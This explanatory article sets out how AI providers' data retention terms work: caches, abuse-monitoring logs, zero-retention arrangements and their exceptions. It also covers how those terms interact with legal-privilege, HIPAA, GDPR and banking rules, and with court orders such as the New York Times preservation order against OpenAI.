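# Data retention terms and which organisations can use frontier AI models

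## What happens to the data an organisation sends to a model?

Most organisations that use a large language model send text and files over the internet to a company that runs the model, and that company's computers send back an answer. Data retention terms are the contract clauses that set whether the company may store the material afterwards, for how long, and who may look at it. A bank or hospital that cannot accept these terms cannot use the model for its confidential work.

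An organisation sends text to a model, called a prompt, and receives a response. The provider is the company that runs the model, which may be the developer (OpenAI with GPT, Anthropic with Claude, Google with Gemini) or a cloud company that sells access to other firms' models. Retention means the provider stores prompts, responses or files after answering the request.

### The path of one request

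Suppose an analyst at a bank gives a model a confidential loan file as a PDF and asks which loan conditions the borrower is close to breaching. The bank's software sends the question and the file to the model's provider through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

The data travels encrypted and is decrypted on the provider's side when it arrives, because the model needs plain text. Another company may handle this step. According to OpenAI's API documentation, a service run by the network firm Cloudflare handles decryption for OpenAI's American and European addresses, within the region the customer has chosen.

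The servers then split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate intermediate numbers for them, called key-value states, which let the model refer back to earlier passages while it writes. This processing does not change the model. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that they do not store prompts or responses. If any of the loan file is still at the provider an hour later, some system around the model has saved it.

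Automated classifiers also check the prompt and the response for forbidden content. On Microsoft's platform this filter runs in real time, and the classifier models keep no text. Checking each exchange separately requires no data retention. The response goes back to the bank, whose own software may well save a copy, and the bank is responsible for that copy.

After the model answers, the first thing likely to remain is a cache. The analyst will probably ask a second question about the same file, and processing the whole PDF again would waste time and money, so the provider saves the intermediate numbers. OpenAI says its prompt cache holds these key-value numbers, not the tokens. It may keep them, encrypted, on the machine that did the work for at most 24 hours. Google uses ordinary memory first and, on some models, moves the overflow to durable storage. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent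 Platform and zero data retention* describes a setting that turns off durable storage for customers whose policy forbids storing data at rest, that is, on a disk or similar medium. Whether a cache counts as retention depends partly on how retention is defined. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, has raised that question about caches that work without the customer asking for them.

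Providers also keep a more obvious copy in abuse monitoring logs, which they use to find customers who break their usage rules. OpenAI's logs may contain the prompt, the response and the results of classifiers run on both. By default, OpenAI generates these logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft may store a sample of a customer's prompts and responses separately for human reviewers, but only when its automated system finds signs of abuse. That sample would most likely not include an ordinary question about a loan.

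What happens to the PDF depends on how the bank's software sends it, which the analyst never sees. If the software puts the file inside the request, the provider treats it as part of the prompt. If the software uploads the file first so that later questions can refer to it, the file becomes application state, which is data the provider stores because a feature needs it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes this distinction. A PDF sent inside the request can fall under a zero-retention agreement. One uploaded through the company's Files API stays until someone deletes it or it expires, and Anthropic warns customers that this holds even if they have such an agreement.

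The last step is deletion, which happens at different times for different copies. The cache is erased within hours, the log at the end of its retention period, and the uploaded file when the bank deletes it. Two events can delay deletion. If an automated system flags an exchange, the provider may keep it much longer, for up to two years at Anthropic. A court can also impose a legal hold, a duty to preserve data for litigation. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs obtained an order that made OpenAI keep consumer and API content it would normally have erased. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives 26 September 2025 as the day that duty ended. The order did not affect business customers whose prompts OpenAI had never stored.

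### Separate questions, separate answers

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a provider can promise not to train on a customer's data and still keep a copy of it. Buyers often ask only about training. Under its default API terms, OpenAI has not trained on customers' data since March 2023 unless they opt in, but it still logs that data. The bank's loan file would not be used for training, but it would stay on OpenAI's servers for up to a month. The 2025 court order extended storage indefinitely for the customers it reached, while OpenAI's policy on training stayed the same.

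Storage is also separate from human review. Google has a category of "Google Frontier Models", which in November 2026 contained one model, a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google Cloud may log prompts and responses to it for up to 30 days, but has no right to let staff read them if the customer has signed a Cloud Master Agreement. It describes these logs as adhering to zero-retention standards because they sit in the customer's own environment and nobody reviews them. That stretches the term, since the logs are still stored. A bank whose policy forbids stored copies should not accept this arrangement, though it might if its policy forbids only human reading. Microsoft offers an automated review in which AI models analyse prompts and responses without storing them. The DeepLearning.AI article cautions that a promise that employees cannot see the content does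 not establish what the provider's software can see, which matters for both designs.

Data residency is a provider's promise to keep data in a particular country or region. Customers easily confuse where the provider stores data with where the model processes it. OpenAI lists ten regions for storage but offers processing in only three of them, the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a bank selects Canada, OpenAI stores its data there but may still process a loan file elsewhere and hold it there temporarily. Residency also excludes most metadata, meaning data about use (accounts, volumes, billing) rather than the content of prompts and responses. To use any region outside the United States, an OpenAI customer must first get approval for stricter controls on abuse logging.

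With customer-managed keys, the customer controls the encryption keys, so stored data is readable only where the customer permits it. Google keeps its ordinary abuse logs in the region the customer picked but does not encrypt them under the customer's keys. The bank's compliance officer could therefore accept where the logs are stored but object to how they are encrypted. OpenAI applies customer-managed keys to application state, but several of its products do not support them.

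### Why the route matters

The bank in the example called the developer's API directly. It could have reached the same model in other ways, each with its own contract.

Someone with a personal ChatGPT account decides when to delete a chat. As OpenAI described its plans in 2025, each employee makes that decision on the Team subscription, while the employer's administrators set the retention period on Enterprise. A bank analyst who pastes a loan file into a personal account puts it under terms the bank never reviewed. Data may also be stored under a business plan. Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement for the API does not cover the chat windows of its Team and Enterprise plans, so a bank with that arrangement can still have its staff's chats stored.

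When an organisation uses a model through a cloud platform, either the platform or the model maker may be the processor, which is the term in data protection law for the company that handles data on a customer's behalf. The product name does little to show which company it is. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the processor for Claude on its model service, Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic is the processor on Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, and the company that manages each version is its processor. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote in June 2026 that regulated and European organisations had chosen Bedrock over buying directly from the model makers because the makers never saw their data on Bedrock.

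These differences affect whether organisations approve a model. When Claude became generally available on Foundry in mid-2026, Microsoft offered worldwide or American processing, but no option confined to the European Union. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected practitioners' comments from social media. One who works with a large Dutch bank reported that the bank does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. Another found OpenAI's models on the same platform "much easier to get approved", since Microsoft runs those itself and can confine them to the European Union. These comments cannot show how common such refusals are, but Microsoft's own list of options confirms the obstacle they describe.

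Finally, an organisation may use a model through another company's software. Its contract is then with the software company, which has its own contract with the model's developer. GitHub has zero-retention agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for its programming assistant, Copilot. Microsoft treats Anthropic as a subprocessor for ordinary Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, and applies its own data terms.

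Those arrangements do not cover every model. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5, a rule that led to a dispute with customers in 2026. Microsoft classes the model separately in its office software, and AWS's *Data retention* describes special steps for it on Bedrock. The routes compare as follows for a customer without an exemption.

| Route to Claude Fable 5 | Who holds the stored content | What the customer must do | Source |
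|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Have 30-day retention switched on | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, which does not share it with Anthropic | Permit human review by AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google, in the customer's chosen region | Accept a safety addendum for each project | Google Cloud |
| GitHub Copilot (July 2026) | Anthropic | Enable the model for the organisation | GitHub |
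| Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2026) | Anthropic, under its own terms | Opt in, as the model is off by default | Microsoft |

Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of what happens to data on Google Cloud. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing of the stored data with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic states that the data stays within Google's environment. Both statements were in place in November 2026. One may be out of date, but a bank's lawyers would want to know which one before signing a contract.

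### Retention terms as a gate

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, the provider does not store prompts or responses after it has processed a request. An organisation usually needs the provider's approval for this. Each provider lists exceptions, such as content it must keep by law and features that cannot work without storage.

Many organisations sort their information into classes, such as public, internal and confidential, and a security or legal team decides which services may receive each class. The team treats retention terms as pass-or-fail conditions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests asking whether the provider keeps prompts, responses, logs, metadata or safety signals, whether any human can reach the content, where the monitoring data is stored, who controls the keys, and which jurisdictions can access the infrastructure.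 One unacceptable answer may exclude a model from confidential work while leaving it available for press releases. This is why PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores.

On Bedrock the gate is a piece of software. AWS arranges its retention settings in order, from the strictest to the most permissive:

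none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

Under the "none" setting, AWS stores nothing. "Default" applies the model's own policy, and "aws_review" lets AWS staff read stored content. The last setting is left over from when it meant sharing content with the model's maker, which AWS says it does not do today. Every model has a minimum setting, and customers can use the model only if their own setting is at or above that minimum. AWS uses the project's setting if there is one, then the account's, and otherwise the model's default.

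Suppose the bank sets its account to "none" and lets its projects inherit that setting. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts it, so the analyst can use the model and AWS keeps nothing. Fable 5 requires at least "aws_review", so Bedrock lists it as unavailable and rejects requests to it. If the bank allows storage but still forbids human review, Fable 5 remains unavailable. The bank could instead raise the setting for a single project that handles only public documents. AWS would still store nothing from Opus 4.8 in that project, because the setting only permits retention and Opus 4.8 doesn't require it. Administrators can also write a policy that stops anyone in the organisation from choosing a looser setting. But the account setting applies to only one AWS region, and any region without a setting uses each model's default.

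Anthropic and Google also restrict access. Anthropic's API rejects requests to Fable 5 from an organisation that doesn't have data retention switched on, but the organisation can switch it on for one workspace and leave the others at zero retention. Google requires the person who accepts its addendum to have authority to bind the organisation, and administrators can withhold permission to accept it.

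Restricting access to a model does not necessarily restrict the features around it. Anthropic does not stop a ZDR customer from using a feature that stores data, but treats doing so as a decision to step outside the arrangement for that data. A programmer at the bank who switches from sending PDFs inside requests to uploading them separately could therefore take those files outside the terms the legal team approved, without seeing an error message. Anthropic's rules are stricter for customers under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and the API generally blocks features that their agreement doesn't cover.

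Zero data retention (ZDR) also depends on the provider's agreement. OpenAI requires prior approval. Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation, so a bank that creates a new organisation for a subsidiary has to ask again. For models that normally require retention, AWS and the model's developer consider each account and each model separately.

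## Why do organisations object to a provider keeping their data?

Few laws forbid a provider to keep prompts for 30 days. Most organisations that refuse such a log have a narrower reason, such as a law that lets them share confidential material only on certain conditions, or a contract that tells their own customers who will hold it. Others have no such obligation but don't want someone else to hold a second copy. If the only obstacle is a missing contract, the provider can sign one, but it can't release the organisation from a promise made to somebody else.

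### Lawyers: confidentiality and privilege

Most American states base their confidentiality rule for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6. A lawyer may not reveal information about a client's case unless the client consents, the work implies permission, or an exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to keep outsiders from getting access to the information.

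In July 2024 the association applied this rule to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers may put client information into an AI tool, but they must first assess how likely other people are to see it. They should read the terms of use and privacy policy, or ask somebody who has. If the tool learns from what users type, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion also repeats older advice about cloud services, that lawyers should find out whether the provider keeps the information and whether it will notify the firm of a breach or a subpoena. Under this advice a firm could accept a 30-day log if the provider owed it an enforceable duty of confidentiality. The opinion is only advisory, since states discipline lawyers under their own rules.

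Privilege is a separate rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer. The client can lose this protection by sharing them with an outsider. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff apparently became the first American judge to consider how privilege applies to a defendant's chats with a public AI service. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the chats.

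Rakoff ruled that privilege did not protect them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had not used it on his lawyers' instructions. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and responses, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. When Heppner's lawyers pointed out that he had typed in things they had told him, Rakoff answered that he had waived any privilege in those things by doing so.

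Lawyers disagree about how far the Heppner ruling extends. The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that it does not mean using AI automatically waives privilege. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that its reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Rakoff left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed its use. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with Warner v. Gilbarco, in which the court protected material prepared with AI for litigation.

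Heppner gives a firm with a negotiated contract little legal support for refusing all retention. The government got the documents from Heppner's house, so Anthropic's storage played no part in how they were found. A zero-retention contract that also barred training and disclosure would have resolved the confidentiality problem, but Claude would still not have been his lawyer. The case is a much stronger reason to read the privacy policy, since the judge quoted one against the defendant.

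### Health records

American hospitals, insurers and most doctors fall under HIPAA. A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate". The hospital must have a written business associate agreement with the company before sending it any patient information. A hospital that sends a patient's record to a model without this agreement breaks the law, even if the provider deletes the record immediately.

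With an agreement in place, the provider may store the record. The agreement must limit what the provider does with patient information, require it to protect the information and report breaches, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy what it holds, if feasible. HIPAA's privacy rule sets no maximum storage period, so 30-day retention does not in itself violate HIPAA, despite the common claim that it does. It can be a violation for a particular customer, for example one whose agreement does not cover the model or feature in question, or promises that the provider will keep nothing.

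Zero retention doesn't remove the need for a business associate agreement either. The US Department of Health and Human Services' 2016 guidance on cloud computing counts a company that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate, even if the company has no key. The department exempts conduits, such as the postal service, but keeps that exemption narrow. A model provider would be very unlikely to qualify, because it has to read a record to answer a question about it.

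Human review is harder to reconcile with the rules on patient information. A hospital must generally limit what it discloses to the minimum necessary for the purpose, and a provider's employee who reads a flagged conversation about a patient is one more person with access. An agreement can allow a business associate to use patient information for its own management and administration. A hospital's lawyers would want written confirmation of whether this covers searching logs for misuse.

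### Personal data under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor must follow the controller's instructions. An organisation that sends its customers' details to a model is normally the controller, and the provider is its processor. Storage counts as processing, so the provider also needs the organisation's instructions to keep the data.

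Article 5 of the GDPR prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, but it sets no limit in days. Britain kept nearly the same text after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises that the law sets no specific time limits and that organisations must justify the period they choose. Whether 30-day retention is lawful therefore depends on whether someone can show why the purpose takes 30 days, and even a single day needs a justification. People who say that 30-day retention "violates GDPR" usually haven't checked whether the period is justified.

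A stronger objection is that the provider keeps logs at least partly for its own purposes. When a bank asks a model to summarise a loan file, it does not ask the provider to search a month of such requests for signs of misuse. The provider does this at least partly to enforce its own rules. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis, and the bank needs one for passing the data on. The provider might rely on legitimate interests, which the regulation's preamble expressly connects with network security. Detecting requests for help with a weapon is a related but not identical purpose. Health data and other sensitive categories also require an exception under Article 9. The bank could avoid many of these problems by instructing the provider, in the contract, to monitor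 for abuse on its behalf, but whether a regulator would accept that description depends on how much say the bank really had.

A processor also needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor, called a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each change and give it a chance to object. For example, a payroll company that adds an AI assistant to its software has to notify every employer it serves about the model provider, and any of them may refuse. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised controllers to have the identity of every sub-processor in the chain readily available.

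A person can ask a controller to erase their data, and the controller must reply without undue delay, normally within a month. Automatically deleting logs after 30 days roughly fits that deadline. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return all the data, whichever the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep a copy. That exception doesn't cover an American court order, which became a practical problem in 2025.

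### Banks and non-public information

American banks may share customers' non-public personal information with a service provider, which may use it only for the permitted purpose. Federal security standards also require banks to choose these providers carefully and bind them by contract to protect the data. In 2023 the three main federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on how to do this, covering checks before signing, subcontractors, monitoring, and the return or destruction of data when the contract ends. The guidance is not legally binding, but examiners use it, so a bank that accepts a new retention term should expect to explain why. These requirements do not prohibit a provider from keeping logs for 30 days, but they make approval slow and expensive.

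A small class of documents is subject to stricter legal limits. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines a national bank, the examination reports remain the regulator's property. The bank may show them to a consultant only if the consultant agrees in writing not to pass them on or use them for anything outside its contract with the bank. A provider that reserves the right to search stored prompts for its own enforcement would struggle to agree to that. A compliance officer who wants a model to summarise an examination report therefore has a legal problem, whereas the analyst with the loan file mostly has paperwork to complete.

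Investment banks also worry about price-sensitive information, such as the terms of an unannounced merger. Securities firms must maintain written policies to prevent its misuse, and many keep a list of everyone who knows about a deal. They can't list the provider's reviewers because they don't know who the reviewers are.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier will process and store data, and to ensure they get their data back if the supplier fails. A provider can store data and still meet these conditions if it is willing to negotiate.

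### Promises to customers, and trade secrets

An organisation's own contracts often restrict data sharing more tightly than any statute. A consulting firm signs a confidentiality agreement that names who may receive the client's documents. Corporate clients send their law firms pages of rules on outside technology. If a software company promises its customers that no third party will store their files, a 30-day log at the model provider puts the company in breach, even though no law prohibits the log. The customer can sue or leave, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice.

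Such promises are also slow to undo. If the software company has 400 customers, it may need to amend 400 contracts before it can use a model that requires retention. If even one customer refused, the company would have to build a way to keep that customer's files away from the model.

The legal objection based on trade secrets is weaker than companies sometimes suggest. American and European law protect a secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. A provider that has signed a confidentiality clause has such a duty, so storing a formula for 30 days under a business contract should not destroy the protection. The protection is much less secure if an engineer pastes the formula into a personal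 account. A chip designer may still decide that no outside copy of its designs is worth the risk. That caution may well be sensible, since a court can award damages for a leaked design but can't undo what competitors have learned. The fear that providers will train on business data is a similar kind of caution.

### Breach

Any copy of their data that a provider keeps can leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats.

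It is possible to work out roughly how much retention adds. Suppose a customer sends the same amount of text each day, the provider keeps it for R days, and an intruder can read both the log and the live traffic for T days before anyone notices. The intruder gets

R + T days of text

If a provider retains nothing, an intruder in its live system can take only the text processed during the intrusion. A 30-day log raises the loss from one day of text to 31 if the intrusion lasts a day, but only from about 180 days to 210 if it lasts six months. Zero retention therefore helps most against quick thefts and against intruders who reach only the storage. It doesn't protect against an intruder who stays in the live system for months.

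When a provider loses data, the organisation using it may also have to report the breach and tell its own customers, even though it didn't run the log. Under HIPAA, the provider has at most 60 days from discovering a breach to notify the hospital, which must then ensure that patients are told. Under the GDPR, the organisation, as controller, generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

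### Compelled disclosure

Courts and prosecutors can demand documents from whoever has them. In American civil cases, a party must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". If a bank holds the only record of its prompts, an opponent has to ask the bank, whose lawyers can object or claim privilege. If the provider also has a copy, the opponent can demand it from the provider, and the bank may have to rely on the provider to object on its behalf. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad, such as in a European data centre.

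The best-documented example is the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, which led to the company's 2025 legal hold. The Times sued in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. To prove that, the publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users, and in January 2025 they asked for an order to stop OpenAI from deleting those records. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete.

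OpenAI did not commit to doing so, and the publishers asked again. On 13 May 2025 Wang (2025), in *Order*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. This applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. A few days later Wang declined a request to reconsider, because it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. OpenAI then filed an objection with the district judge, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

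The type of account decided who was affected, as OpenAI explained to customers:

| Product | Did the order apply? | Reason for exemption |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | |
| ChatGPT Team | Yes | |
| API on default terms | Yes | |
| API with zero data retention | No | OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | Wang clarified on 27 May that the order excluded it |
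| ChatGPT Edu | No | OpenAI listed it as unaffected |

A small company on the Team plan, or a software firm using the API on default terms, found that OpenAI was keeping text it had promised to erase within 30 days. Although OpenAI stored Enterprise customers' chats, the judge interpreted the order as not covering them. A judge in another case could interpret such an order differently.

The broad duty lasted four and a half months, ending as of 26 September 2025 under a settlement of the dispute that Wang approved on 9 October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to go on preserving data from certain accounts on an agreed list of domains. OpenAI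 described the stored material as "limited historical" data from April to September 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access. In October 2025 it said it was not giving this data to the Times or the court at that time.

### The chats that OpenAI did hand over

The publishers obtained a different set of chats, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business (formerly Team) and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It also excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

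The two sides then disputed whether OpenAI had to produce all 20 million conversations or only the relevant ones. In its brief, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations related to their works, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find those with search terms and to analyse the rest through metadata. It also warned that a text can still be harmful after names and account numbers are removed; a chat about a trading strategy, for example, still contains the strategy.

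Wang ordered production of the whole sample in November 2025, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order enough to safeguard privacy. The unrelated chats were also relevant because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein found that users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they had voluntarily given to OpenAI and that OpenAI "retains in the normal course of its business". Six weeks later Rakoff quoted those words against Heppner. Ordinary retention had become part of the argument for disclosure, and that ought to worry a company's lawyers more than the preservation order does.

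OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang called the sample unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) notes that these logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes Wang's instruction that the parties agree on how to protect the identities of users in the logs.

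In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company kept deleting chats after the May order, so that it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample, and that it destroyed virtually all of its API logs. They also allege that, soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copying in the newspaper's complaint. If so, the provider used its business customers' stored text in its own defence. According to the motion, OpenAI said that the ChatGPT Enterprise logs were not in its possession, custody or control. OpenAI disputes the charge of misconduct, and MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) summarises its reply. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the underlying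 case was still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment in early November.

The chats in the 20 million sample came from consumers, so the documented harm to business customers was unwanted storage. Other AI companies face similar demands. In a suit by music publishers, a California court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records, though OpenAI says Anthropic had offered the sample voluntarily.

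### Firms that must keep records anyway

A sceptic might find it odd for a regulated firm to object to a provider keeping its data for 30 days, since such firms already keep large archives themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, requires broker-dealers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

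But a provider's abuse log doesn't help the broker meet this duty, because it is deleted after a month and the broker can't search it or produce it for an examiner. The rule also requires that electronic records either can't be rewritten or carry an audit trail of every change. The broker still has to save its own copy of any AI-written message it sends to a client. It is less clear whether it must save a private prompt that never leaves the firm, because that may not count as a business communication. Zero retention makes the firm's own archive more important, because if the firm's software fails to save an exchange, there is no other copy.

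The dispute is about who holds the copy and what they may do with it. A firm decides who can access its own archive, when to delete records and how to answer a subpoena. It may well rent the storage from an outside company, which Rule 17a-4 allows if the company gives the regulator a written undertaking about access to the records. So a broker that says it can never let a third party hold its data is probably describing a policy it doesn't follow. Its real objection is to a provider that searches the data for its own purposes, under terms the provider can change.

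The archive creates its own risk, whatever the firm agrees with its provider. An opponent can demand the prompts from the firm, and investigators can seize them with a warrant, as they did at Heppner's house.

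## What do providers' retention terms say, and what does "zero" leave out?

How much of an organisation's text a provider holds often depends less on the model than on the contract and on which company runs the model. Four companies, for example, offer OpenAI's commercial models on different terms. OpenAI keeps logs of all use of its own API for up to 30 days, and Google Cloud does the same for the GPT models named Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon stores only the exchanges that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days, according to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Accounts of Microsoft's terms differ. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's reply to a customer, says that data is stored for up to 30 days and that OpenAI has no access to it. Microsoft's documentation describes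 storing only a sample, and only after signs of abuse. A customer with no special agreement would probably have less text stored on Bedrock than with OpenAI directly.

The terms compare as follows, leaving aside Anthropic's covered models, which have a 30-day rule of their own.

| Route | Default storage for abuse monitoring | Zero-retention option | Who qualifies | Human review | Main exceptions | Terms and date |
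|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | All use, up to 30 days | ZDR | Customers OpenAI approves | None under ZDR, except flagged images | Features that store data; models OpenAI withdraws by notice | OpenAI, 23 Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic API | 30 days on the "standard" setting | ZDR | Organisations Anthropic approves | Not specified for flagged content | Flagged content, up to 2 years; features that store data | Anthropic, Nov 2026 |
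| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Yes, if the customer also turns off other storage | Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement | Google staff may read flagged prompts | Search and Maps add-ons | Google Cloud, Oct–Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | All use, up to 30 days | For some models | Projects the model's developer approves | Google staff may read flagged prompts | Logs are outside customer-managed keys | Google Cloud, 23 Nov 2026 |
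| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | None | Already the default | All customers | Nothing logged to read | Some cybersecurity work, up to 30 days | Google Cloud, undated; exception 23 Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged exchanges, up to 30 days | Full ZDR | "Eligible" customers who ask AWS | AWS describes automated checks | Four open-weight models escape the rule | AWS, after Aug 2026 |
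| Claude on Bedrock | Each model's own policy | The "none" setting | Any customer | Nothing stored to read | Features that need storage stop working | AWS, undated, June 2026 or later |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Up to 30 days | Modified abuse monitoring | Managed customers who meet extra criteria | Yes, unless Microsoft approves the change | Features that store data | Microsoft, 2025 |
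| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's terms | By arrangement with Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | As for Anthropic's API | Anthropic, Nov 2026 |

Google has the clearest eligibility rule for its own models, since eligibility depends on which contract the customer signed. OpenAI and Anthropic refer applicants to their sales teams and don't publish their criteria. Microsoft considers "managed customers", those with a Microsoft account team. A reason it accepts is that the customer doesn't have the right to let Microsoft store and read its prompts. A small clinic may not have an account team, even though it has much the same duties to its patients as a hospital chain.

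Approval also has drawbacks. OpenAI makes customers with reduced logging responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review.

### OpenAI's options

OpenAI describes six ways of handling content it might otherwise log for safety. Two of them use Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that runs automated checks across many requests without giving staff access to the text.

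| Option | What is kept for safety monitoring | Who stores it | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Not ruled out |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Flagged images only | OpenAI | Yes |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Flagged images only | OpenAI | Yes |
| ZDR with PSP | Prompts and responses | The customer | No, except flagged images |
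| Private Retention with PSP, formerly Eyes Off | Prompts and responses, encrypted | OpenAI | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Exchanges that classifiers flag | OpenAI | Yes |

OpenAI may keep logs beyond the default period if the law requires it, or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR treat abuse logs identically, so a buyer could easily confuse them, but they treat application state differently. OpenAI's Responses API, which many developers use to build agents, stores each response for at least 30 days by default so that a program can refer back to it. Modified Abuse Monitoring doesn't change that default, so a company exempt from the logs could still have a month of responses on OpenAI's servers if its programmers hadn't turned off the "store" setting. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats the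 setting as off even if a request turns it on.

An administrator can also choose ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a single project, or remove both from it, so a compliance officer who has seen the organisation's approval still needs to check the project's setting.

### OpenAI's right to withdraw zero retention

In its terms, OpenAI reserves the right to apply Private Retention and Safety Retention. It may make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers if it gives them advance written notice, but it doesn't commit to a minimum notice period.

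The clause requires no reason for Private Retention. OpenAI then stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. It is not entirely clear how much OpenAI stores, because the general clause covers customer content without qualification, while OpenAI's notes on its Decisions API, which follows the same policy, mention flagged content and a sample of requests.

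Safety Retention must be reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". When it is, OpenAI may keep and read what its classifiers flag, and the rest of the customer's traffic stays under the old terms.

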